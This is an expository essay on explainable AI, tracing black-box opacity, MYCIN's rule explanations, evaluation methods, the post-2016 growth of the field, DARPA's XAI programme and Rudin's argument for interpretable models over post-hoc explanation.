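# Explainable AI: why explaining black-box models after the fact became a research priority after 2016

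## Black-box models and explanations given after the fact

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that aims to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. It mainly studies black-box models, which are models whose route from input to output people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because the owner keeps it secret. By the mid-2010s such models were being used in decisions where an error could deny someone a job or their liberty. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, mentions programs that approved credit, filtered job applications and predicted for courts whether a defendant would reoffend. Research on explaining these models grew quickly after 2016. Most of it went into post-hoc explanation, which leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate procedure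 after training to explain its behaviour.

### How a model learns, and why people cannot read the result

In supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that most of this research deals with, a training algorithm finds a rule from examples instead of a person writing it. A bank, for example, might have records of past loans, each with input features (income, existing debt, years in the current job) and a label showing whether the borrower repaid. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. For many kinds of model, training starts with arbitrary parameter values, then repeatedly computes predictions for the examples, measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, until the error stops falling. The engineers then test the model on loans they had set aside. Low error is the criterion throughout, and it usually doesn't matter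 whether a person could make sense of the parameters.

The form of the formula determines how readable the result is. In the simplest case the model computes a weighted sum, score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and with five features a loan officer can read off the five weights. A deep neural network stacks such sums in layers. Each unit in the first layer computes its own weighted sum of all the inputs and, in a common design, replaces negative results with zero. Each unit in the next layer does the same with the outputs of the first. A small network with 30 input features and two layers of 100 units, feeding a single output, has 13,301 parameters, and there is no reason to expect any one of them to stand for "too much debt". The effect of income on the output depends on which units are at zero, and that depends on all the other features.

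Tree ensembles are also black boxes, for a different reason. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests, and anyone can follow a short one. An ensemble combines the answers of hundreds of trees, so although each test is easy to read, there are too many for anyone to keep in mind at once. With 500 trees, each ten tests deep, a single prediction takes 5,000 tests, and the ensemble has up to 512,000 end points.

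Lipton used cases like this to question the common belief that some types of model are inherently interpretable. He distinguished three meanings of "transparent". A model is simulatable if a person can step through the entire calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has a plain meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution. A linear model with thousands of features is not simulatable, and one with heavily engineered features is not decomposable. Even simple weights can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

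Models can be opaque because of secrecy or lack of expertise as well as complexity, as Jenna Burrell argued in an often-cited 2016 article. A lender may refuse to disclose even a simple scoring formula, and a published formula may mean nothing to an applicant who has never studied statistics. Each kind of opacity needs a different remedy. A court order or a disclosure law can deal with secrecy, and an expert witness can deal with lack of expertise, but none of these makes a network with millions of parameters readable, even to its own engineers. A model can also avoid one kind of opacity and still have another. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models with logistic regression, a form of weighted sum, and gave interpretability as a reason. That helps FICO's analysts but does little for a borrower who cannot obtain the weights.

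### Programs that printed their own reasoning

People wanted AI programs to explain themselves long before deep learning. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on infections and antibiotics using if–then rules collected from medical experts. One rule was roughly: if the organism is gram-negative and its shape is a coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program turned such rules into explanations. The programmers built every rule from a library of 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate any rule into a sentence. It also kept a log, called the "history tree", of each goal it had pursued and each rule it had tried.

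A physician could query that log during a consultation. When MYCIN prompted the physician to say whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, typing WHY displayed the rule that required the answer, along with which of its conditions were already established and which were still open. Typing WHY again displayed the rule for the next higher goal, which used the organism's category to identify the organism. Typing HOW displayed the rule that had established an earlier fact, or a note that the physician had entered it.

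Explanation was an early goal of the project, but not at first its main concern. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's retrospective, traces the WHY command to a debugging aid that displayed the current rule in LISP code. Team members at the weekly meeting thought an English version would be useful to doctors. A later survey of 200 physicians supported this view, with good explanations coming first among their requirements for an acceptable consultation program.

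The rules MYCIN printed were almost guaranteed to be accurate, because the program translated them from the rules it was applying. But it could not explain why those rules were correct. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a rule linking residence in California's San Joaquin Valley to a particular type of infection. MYCIN could display the rule, but users had to supply the reason for it from memory, which a specialist might be able to do but a student could not. William Clancey, who had worked on the explanation facility, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that such rules condense deeper models of disease and that only this deeper knowledge can justify them. An exact account of what a program did can therefore leave open whether the program was right to do it, which remains a problem in the field.

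With learned models, even an exact record of how a system reached its output became unreadable. An engineer can log every operation of a neural network, but the log consists of thousands or billions of multiplications on unnamed numbers. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the American defence research agency's call for proposals, attributed this to AI's own success: rule-based systems could produce a readable trace but were costly and brittle, and the learned models that replaced them worked better but were less explainable.

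### What the terms mean

An interpretable model is simple enough that people can read its decision rule directly, as drivers can check a parking charge against the car park's tariff board. A post-hoc explanation comes from outside the model. For example, a cook may season by feel and be unable to say how, while a colleague who tastes twenty of her dishes reports that she adds more salt whenever there are potatoes. The report may be useful and correct, but it is the colleague's summary of her behaviour, not her recipe. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes the same distinction between transparency, which concerns how a model functions internally, and post-hoc interpretation, which concerns how it behaved and why. Lipton adds that people are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense, since the processes by which they decide and explain may well be distinct.

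A local explanation covers one output, such as why a bank turned down a particular application, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, such as which characteristics generally count in an applicant's favour. The two are easy to confuse. Lipton gives the example of a saliency map, which highlights the pixels to which an image classifier's output is most sensitive. The map applies only to a single image, and changing one pixel can produce a very different map.

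Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. People also give unfaithful explanations, as when a university attributes its admissions decisions to "leadership" but made them for reasons it would rather not disclose. Lipton cited reporting that such words have often hidden racial or gender discrimination, and he feared that machine learning would produce similarly misleading explanations. He pointed to an early system in which one model chose moves in a game and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, supplied the commentary. The commentary could sound plausible without describing how the first model chose its moves.

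Researchers disagree about how faithful a post-hoc explanation can be. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that a second model which matched the black box completely would be an interpretable version of it, so any true post-hoc explanation must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This seems hasty, because it conflates accuracy with completeness, which their own glossary distinguishes. For example, "the model would have approved this application if the applicant had 2,000 less debt" can be exactly true of a network that nobody understands. The argument does show that a short explanation of a large model has to leave most of it out, and the reader usually cannot tell what is missing.

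Some writers treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, while others base theories on the difference between them. Afroogh and colleagues still found no settled usage in 2026.

### What explanations are for

Many automated systems are accepted without explanations. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the examples of postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Such systems need no explanations because mistakes have minor consequences or long use has shown that the system works. They argue that explanation becomes necessary when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify, as when they estimate a missile's position. By contrast, nobody can list every situation a self-driving car must handle or every form of unfairness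 in lending. A year earlier, Lipton had similarly argued that people ask for interpretations when the score that training optimises differs from what they care about in use.

The MYCIN team gave five reasons for wanting a program to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The reasons given for explaining learned models are similar, but also include duties towards the people affected.

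Scientists want to use a model that predicts well to understand the world, and professionals want more from it than a verdict. An explanation succeeds for a user if it lets them predict what the model will do with a new case. Scientists need more, because a model learns associations, and an accurate description of those associations may not reveal causes. For them, an explanation succeeds if it leads to a hypothesis that holds up in an experiment.

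**Trust.** Users want to know when to depend on a model, and organisations that have paid for one want their staff to use it. Lipton distinguished several meanings of trust. If it means confidence that the model will perform well, a good test record should be enough and explanation adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease, an explanation might make users comfortable whether or not the model deserves it. A more useful sense concerns which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over control does little harm if the model errs where people would too, but much more if it errs where they would have been right. The goal is then appropriate reliance, meaning that users accept the output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An increase in trust does not by itself show that they are doing this.

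The demand for accountability comes from rejected applicants and defendants, and from the courts and regulators who act for them. Lipton set two conditions for a useful explanation. It must make claims that could turn out false, and there must be a way to contest those claims and change the decision if they are wrong. An explanation that only reassures the applicant meets neither condition. Lipton found that published research had hardly addressed how to contest such claims.

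**Monitoring.** People who run or audit a deployed model need to know whether its good results depend on patterns that will hold. Lipton recounts a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. An explanation succeeds at monitoring when it exposes a fault like this, which accuracy figures alone would miss, before the model does damage.

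Once developers know of a fault, they want to correct it. A correction succeeds if it removes the error without harming performance elsewhere. Yet correction has tended to come last. For example, Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress report by the manager of DARPA's programme, listed user satisfaction, the user's mental model, task performance and trust as measures of a good explanation, and put correctability at the end as "extra credit".

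These aims can conflict. A lender that wants customers to accept its decisions benefits most from an explanation that sounds reasonable, while a customer who wants to challenge a decision needs one that exposes the decision's weak point. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may end up, deliberately or not, with plausible but misleading ones. He concluded that anyone who offers a post-hoc method should specify its objective and provide evidence that the method achieves it.

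### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that researchers had mostly relied on knowing a good explanation when they saw one. They proposed evaluating explanations at three levels, which differ in how closely the test resembles real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real users doing the real task. If a system is supposed to help doctors diagnose, doctors diagnose with it, and the experimenters measure what changes, such as the number of errors caught. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) adds the requirement of a reasonable baseline. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a more demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help other people with the same task. Application-grounded evaluation provides the strongest evidence, but it is slow and expensive.

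Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can stand in for specialists. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation and an input to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, or say what change to the input would produce a different result. The choice of task matters because asking people which explanation is better measures their preferences, and they can prefer an unfaithful one. Predicting the output at least requires the explanation to contain some information about the model.

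Functionally-grounded evaluation scores explanations on a proxy, such as the number of features they use, without involving people. It is cheap, and it may be the only feasible evaluation for an immature method. Its results are evidence about human understanding only if experiments with people have already shown that the proxy tracks it. Even then, different proxies are hard to compare. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to rank a model that uses few features against one that uses few typical examples.

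In 2017, researchers did not yet know which proxies predict success in which applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in every cell. Researchers could use it to work out what tasks that need similar explanations have in common. Since each cell would require an experiment in a real application, they suggested starting with easier tests of specific guesses. One guess was that preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media call for similar explanations, because both require a person to judge a single case quickly.

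## How explainable AI became a field after 2016

When Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed these tests in 2017, explainable AI was only just becoming a field with its own name and funding. Deep learning had advanced rapidly from 2012 onwards, and courts, lenders and employers were using learned models for decisions about people. Since 2015, DARPA had offered research money, the European Union had adopted a new data-protection law, and a risk score used in American courts had set off a public dispute. Researchers had also released free software that could produce an explanation for almost any model. These causes overlap in time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, but they account for different parts of the field's emergence.

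### How fast the literature grew

For *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, Jacovi (2023) collected 5,199 papers published up to December 2022. He searched titles and abstracts for twenty terms, including "explainability", "saliency" and "feature attribution", and kept papers that matched at least two. He then added papers from published reading lists and by following citations. Computer science dominated the collection and drove its overall growth. In other subjects, growth was fastest in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and in medicine it was exponential.

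Jacovi warns that his method favours computer science, influential papers and papers that use the field's current vocabulary. The last bias makes the field harder to date, because a researcher who wrote about "rule extraction" in 2012 and "explainable AI" in 2019 might appear in the collection only for the second paper. Some of the growth is therefore probably due to researchers adopting a new label.

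In its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) counted 89 papers on transparency and explainability at six AI conferences in 2019, 134 in 2020, 189 in 2021, 231 in 2022, 393 in 2023 and 355 in 2024. Although the number fell in 2024, papers on responsible AI as a whole, which includes fairness, privacy and security, rose from 992 to 1,278 that year, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025). Researchers may have started using other labels, such as mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal computations), but a single year's fall could also be chance.

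The evidence for 2025 is weaker. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), analysed 1,521 papers from OpenAlex, an open index of academic publications. They found few papers before 2018, a slow rise from 2019, a steep one after 2020 and a peak in 2023 and 2024. They attribute the lower figure for 2025 to incomplete indexing. Their search returned exactly 3,000 documents, which may reflect a download limit, and they discarded about half of these, so the result is a better guide to the trend than to the size of the field. They also cite two larger counts by other researchers, 4,781 papers in the Scopus database and 13,961 in Web of Science. These differences show that the total depends heavily on the search terms and the database.

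None of these counts is a share of all machine-learning papers, which also multiplied over the same period, so a fourfold increase between 2019 and 2024 doesn't show that explainability took up a larger part of the field's effort. Explainable AI has become a large literature but remains a small part of AI research. Shares are available for two conferences, both in 2025. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identified 79 papers on explainability or interpretability among the 2,871 accepted at CVPR, a computer-vision conference (2.8%), and 108 among the 1,978 at ACL, a language-processing conference (5.5%).

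### What each cause explains

Deep learning created much of the need for explanations. In 2012 a neural network made a breakthrough in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, and within a few years the most accurate models for images, speech and text had inner workings that nobody could interpret. The early success with images helps to explain why explainable AI research has paid so much attention to them. Of the papers from 2023 and 2024 that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 46% still demonstrated applications in computer vision, compared with 26% in language.

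The rise of explainable AI after 2016 is hard to attribute to deep learning alone. The opaque techniques that DARPA listed in 2016 included support vector machines and random forests, both widely used well before 2012. Afroogh and colleagues point out that methods for explaining individual classifications also predate DARPA's programme. Many contributors came from outside deep learning. *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* attributes about a third of contributions to the fuzzy-logic community, whose systems use rules with graded terms such as "fairly warm".

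Public controversy made opacity a political issue. In 2016 journalists accused COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, of bias against Black defendants. A rejoinder to their analysis is among the psychology papers that computer scientists in Jacovi's collection cite most. But much of the problem with COMPAS was that its owner did not disclose the full formula, and a new method for visualising neural networks would not have changed that. The dispute helps to explain why funders and the public took an interest in explanations, but not why researchers devoted so much effort to image classifiers.

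The effect of new law is hard to isolate. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and applied it from 2018, and Jacovi found jumps outside computer science in both years. The matching dates are weak evidence of the law's effect, since DARPA's call and the COMPAS dispute also date from 2016. Afroogh and colleagues say the GDPR made explanation necessary for compliance, although lawyers dispute whether it contains a right to an explanation at all. Computer scientists engaged with only a narrow range of legal research. A single article, *Accountable Algorithms*, received 44% of the citations that Jacovi counted from computer-science papers in his collection to law papers. The GDPR gave companies a reason to ask for explanations and researchers a reason to offer them, but it did not specify a method.

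DARPA's funding began too late to explain the first jump, in 2016. Its teams started work in May 2017 and had their first formal evaluations in autumn 2018, so their research may have contributed to the growth of 2018, though a dozen teams can have written only a small fraction of the 5,199 papers. The call for proposals could have had an earlier effect by giving the subject a prominent name and showing that a large funder was interested in it.

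The availability of free tools best explains why so much of the work was post hoc, though it doesn't explain why people wanted explanations in the first place. LIME, from 2016, fits a simple surrogate model around a single prediction, and SHAP, from 2017, divides a prediction among the input features. Both can work with any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs. A medical researcher could therefore add explanations to an existing model without retraining it or understanding its internals, which would have helped the field spread beyond computer science. Jacovi found that the papers introducing LIME and SHAP were the two computer-science papers that computer scientists in the field cited most.

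Deep learning and public concern about automated decisions seem to have created the demand for explanations, and the tools largely determined how researchers met it. DARPA and the GDPR strengthened an existing trend, and the field would probably have grown without them, though perhaps more slowly and under a different name.

### The DARPA programme

DARPA began planning its explainable AI programme in 2015 and spent a year surveying researchers and settling its goals. The programme's managers later recalled that the press was then full of speculation about superintelligence and an AI apocalypse, and that everyone wanted to know how to understand and manage AI systems. The agency published its call for proposals on 10 August 2016, with a deadline of 1 November. Work started in May 2017 and lasted four years.

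In its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), DARPA told applicants to expect eight to twelve development teams, each funded at roughly $800,000 to $2 million per year. It eventually chose eleven. At those rates, the teams would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years, though this estimate is based on planning figures, not actual spending.

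The programme was for users who knew their own subject but not AI. DARPA's examples included an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's alerts deserve more work and a test operator deciding when to use an autonomous system in future missions. These became the two problem areas: classifying events in video, text and other data, and controlling simulated autonomous systems. DARPA told applicants that an explanation only had to provide an understandable rationale for the machine's decision. It did not have to persuade the user that it was correct, and teams did not have to adapt explanations to users with different levels of expertise.

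The call described three possible strategies. The first, deep explanation, meant modifying neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise. A team might change the training data, the arrangement of layers or the measure of error that training reduces. It might also train a second network to describe the first one's decisions in words, much as other networks caption photographs.

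DARPA also asked for new ways to learn interpretable models. Its examples included Bayesian rule lists, which produce a short series of if–then rules, each with a probability, and models of cause and effect. The agency considered these important even if they performed less well.

Model induction, with LIME as the example, treated any existing model as a black box. A program would vary the inputs, observe the outputs and infer a simpler model that behaved approximately the same way. DARPA also suggested that programs might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. This is close to the plausible but misleading commentary that Lipton had warned about that year.

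In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha described what the eleven teams were building. Several worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, through trial and reward.

| Lead organisation | Main approach |
|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Additional networks that explain decisions after training; networks with an explicit modular structure |
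| Charles River Analytics | Experiments on a trained model, used to build a causal model of its behaviour |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Readable graphs that break a scene or task down by space, time and cause |
| Oregon State University | Programs with learned choice points; extra networks that extract features to explain each choice |
| Palo Alto Research Center | Neural networks combined with a model of human cognition, for a simulated drone |
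| Carnegie Mellon University | Readable reinforcement-learning policies; explanations of existing black-box policies |
| SRI International | Networks that display the visual evidence for an answer |
| Raytheon BBN Technologies | Labels for individual neurons, heat maps and similar cases from the training data |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Probabilistic logic models that users can explore and correct |
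| Texas A&M University | Simple models trained to imitate deep ones |
| Rutgers University | Training examples chosen to illustrate a model's decisions |

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. Its first task was to summarise existing theories for the developers. It was then supposed to turn those theories into a computational model to predict how effective an explanation would be. The Naval Research Laboratory was the government's evaluator.

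### How DARPA evaluated explanations

The psychology team modelled explanation as a chain of effects. A good explanation improves the user's mental model, their idea of how the system works. A better mental model helps the user do the task and know when to rely on the system. Evaluators could test every link by assessing the explanation against criteria, asking users how satisfied they were, seeing whether users could predict the system's behaviour in new situations, measuring their performance on the task and checking whether they trusted the right outputs. They could therefore detect explanations that users liked but that did not help them.

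The plan for the first evaluations had four conditions. Users would work with the new system with full, partial and no explanations, and with a state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself. Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates their effect. Comparing the new system with the conventional one tests whether making a model explainable has reduced its accuracy so much that users end up worse off overall.

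Correcting mistakes had a minor place in this scheme. The 2016 call described it as the most sophisticated capability on its list and beyond the reach of most machine-learning techniques of the time, and Gunning's progress report later called it "extra credit". Gunning and Aha's list of measurement categories for the evaluations omits it, so a team could do well with an explanation that revealed a fault but gave the user no way to repair it. A few teams worked on correction anyway, including the Texas group at Dallas, which designed an interface that let users debug a model.

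### The managers' verdict

Under the programme's original plan, developers would spend 18 months demonstrating their systems on problems of their own, then 30 months testing them on common problems set by the evaluator. The managers dropped the common problems because they thought it more valuable to try many approaches in many domains. This made the teams' results harder to compare. If one team tests explanations of answers about photographs and another tests explanations of a drone's flight path, their results don't show which method is better. The table of results that Doshi-Velez and Kim had imagined would have needed the common problems.

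The psychology team produced descriptive models that helped in designing the experiments, but not its computational model, which the managers called "a bridge too far". The evaluator's team, led by Eric Vorm, added a system for scoring the user studies on criteria including the choice of task, participants, hypothesis and analysis.

About 12,700 people took part in these studies. Some 10,800 of them worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. These are large numbers for research on explanation, but crowd workers differ from the analysts and operators for whom DARPA started the programme, so a result from one group may not hold for the other.

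In 2021 the managers and the evaluator concluded in the journal Applied AI Letters that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. A doctor, for instance, would explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. Yet in 2016 DARPA had decided that teams need not adapt explanations to the user's expertise. The managers and evaluator also found that it was still difficult to measure whether an explanation works, and they regarded user studies as the gold standard.

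Two of their findings were more encouraging. The programme had assumed a tension between accuracy and explainability, but some systems performed better when developers trained them to explain themselves. The managers suggested that learning to explain gives a model extra information about the task, but cautioned that this may not hold in every case. The other finding came from Berkeley, where users trusted a system more when it could take their advice than when it only gave explanations. As Lipton had argued, more trust is not the same as appropriate reliance. Still, although the programme had at first treated correction by users as extra credit, the managers now thought systems that both give and accept explanations would be essential to closer cooperation between people and AI.

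The managers were judging their own programme, and they gave no pooled figure for how much explanations had helped the 12,700 participants. Their claim that the programme spurred research elsewhere is plausible but rests on their word. Robert Hoffman, who had written some of the psychology team's essays on explanation, gave a less favourable assessment. Afroogh and colleagues report that he examined 34 explainable systems published between 2019 and 2021 and found that most gave shallow explanations with little or no interaction. The rarest systems, those that adapted through interaction with the user, did most to help people understand them.

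### Did DARPA make post-hoc methods dominant?

Afroogh and colleagues argue that DARPA's programme brought post-hoc methods into the mainstream and treated interpretable models as an afterthought. They say it funded techniques such as LIME and Grad-CAM. It cannot have funded LIME, which was already finished when the 2016 call cited it, a year before the programme began. Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that influenced a classifier's output, is a better example because the Raytheon BBN team included it in its work.

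The call asked for interpretable models by name, which also counts against the idea that they were an afterthought, as does the choice of teams. Going by the descriptions in Gunning and Aha, two of the eleven teams (UCLA and Texas at Dallas) mainly built models meant to be readable, while three (Charles River, Texas A&M and Rutgers) mainly explained models that were already trained. The other six modified neural networks, annotated them or combined several approaches. Some of these classifications are debatable, but under any reasonable one the programme covered more than post-hoc explanation.

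DARPA allowed teams to build explanation interfaces for existing machine-learning methods, and it gave the interface the same weight as the model. This made it respectable to leave the model unchanged and work on what the user saw. Gunning and Aha say the agency preferred the word "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted to make systems understandable through effective explanations. Researchers who adopted that name and goal could easily come to see explanation as something to add to a model.

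Citations suggest that post-hoc methods became the field's common reference points. Of the ten computer-science papers that computer scientists in Jacovi's collection cite most, eight present or analyse methods for explaining trained models, and none of the ten introduces an interpretable model. Some of the eight are older than DARPA's programme. Zeiler and Fergus published their work on visualising the layers of image networks in 2014, before DARPA began planning the programme. Others, including SHAP, came out after the call. The programme may have helped all eight to spread, but it did not start this line of research, since its call cited Zeiler and Fergus's work and LIME.

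### What recent papers contribute

It is less clear which approach dominates recent papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers on explainability from 2023 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences, though their detailed results also include ICLR 2025. About 25% claimed to be primarily about post-hoc explanation, and 50% about models that are interpretable by construction. But only 16% of the papers mainly studied models other than neural networks, so many of the models described as interpretable must have been neural networks with some readable part, rather than rule lists or short decision trees. Another 19% were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, which is post-hoc in the sense that it usually studies a network after training, even if a paper doesn't use the term.

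To produce these figures, the team filtered abstracts by keyword and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer twenty yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. They did not ask the model to judge whether the claims were true. The team checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). Because the sample was so small, the real rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%.

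The survey's main finding is that 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their chief contribution. About 20% emphasised theory, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation is supposed to achieve, and only 11% included a user study. Errors by the language model could not account for the gap between 77% and 11%. The two low figures are less certain, because a 12% error rate could have produced a figure of 11% even if hardly any paper had a user study. The user-study figure was at least consistent, ranging from 9% to 11% across the six conference meetings.

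Researchers have therefore mostly not taken up Doshi-Velez and Kim's call for tests with people, at least at these conferences. They more often test explanations against the model, and in 56% of the papers they claimed to check faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive. User studies were more common at CVPR and ACL in 2025, where the share was about 19% at each, and they are also more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which the survey did not cover.

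Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field should have decided what its methods were meant to achieve before developing them. They consider the objection that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, with theory following later. They reply that deep learning researchers could clearly see progress in rising accuracy on shared tests, and that explainability has no equivalent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that the standardised data needed to track progress on explainability over time do not exist. Moshkovitz and colleagues' argument is persuasive for comparisons between methods, but less so for individual uses, where a developer can see whether an explanation led to a fault in the model. In the survey, 76% of the papers claimed to demonstrate a practical benefit, such as debugging a model, improving its performance or identifying a spurious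 feature.

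## Why explain a black box instead of building a readable model

The usual reason to use a black box is accuracy. If the most accurate models are also the least readable, an organisation that insists on a readable model will make more mistakes, so it seems sensible to keep the black box and explain it afterwards. Gunning and Aha stated this assumption in their account of DARPA's programme. They saw an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability, with deep learning often the most accurate and least explainable technique, and decision trees the most explainable and least accurate.

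DARPA illustrated this tension with a well-known graph that plots learning performance against explainability. It places neural networks high on performance and low on explainability, and decision trees at the opposite end. Gunning and Aha call the graph "notional", and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, pointed out that it has no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also doubted that a measured version would mean much, because comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would show little about readable models in general.

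The assumption that readable models are less accurate had some evidence behind it. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) On a second dataset the gap was only about 0.02, so the size of the trade-off depended on the data, even with the same two methods and the same disease.

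### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth and argued that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. Like Afroogh and colleagues, she reasoned that a surrogate that matched the black box everywhere could replace it, so any other surrogate must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10% of the time, and Rudin concluded that users can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

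An auditor who can run both the black box and its surrogate can check whether they agree on a particular case, but agreement does not show that they reached the output the same way. Suppose a black box predicts rearrest from age and criminal history alone. In the data Rudin had worked with, age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so a surrogate could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. A defendant given that rule as an explanation would be misinformed about the black box, even though the two outputs matched.

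This part of the argument is strong against surrogates but weaker against exact statements about what would have changed one decision, such as the earlier example of the applicant with 2,000 less debt. Rudin thinks such statements are not enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that matters may differ from person to person.

She then argues that the black box is often unnecessary. On tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a meaningful feature such as age or income, she found that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well once analysts have prepared the data properly. Her theoretical explanation uses what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models whose accuracy is close to the best available. Analysts usually cannot tell from a finite dataset which of many different models is right, so this set may be large, and a large, varied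 set probably includes a simple model. The argument makes it plausible that an accurate, readable model exists for a given problem, but does not guarantee that one does or that anyone can find it.

Readability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Much larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and reprocessing the data.

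Rudin suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of this rule would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Rudin wrote that she had not yet met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, though her experience was mainly in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data is tabular. In 2018 FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box for predicting credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead, found no loss of performance, and won one of the prizes.

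### A three-rule list compared with COMPAS

Rudin's best-known evidence is a list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
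4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

A program called CORELS found this list. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), which Rudin co-wrote, explains how it works. CORELS scores each list by its error rate on the training data plus a penalty for every rule. In the COMPAS comparison the penalty was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least one prediction in 200 to be worth adding. Because trying every possible list would take far too long, CORELS builds lists rule by rule and calculates the best score that any extension of an unfinished list could reach. If a complete list has already beaten that score, CORELS discards the unfinished list and all its extensions. When nothing is left to search, the surviving list is provably the best on the training data of all those CORELS could have built from the available conditions.

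The team tested CORELS on 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores in 2013 and 2014. They split the records into ten parts, then trained on nine and tested on the remaining one, using a different test part in each of ten rounds. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the team counted 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. On average, the rule lists were right in 66.5% of cases (standard deviation 1.8 points) and COMPAS in 66.0% (1.9 points). The lists had three or four rules and varied a little between rounds, so the 66.5% average applies to lists of this kind rather than to the exact one above.

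COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. If the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one.

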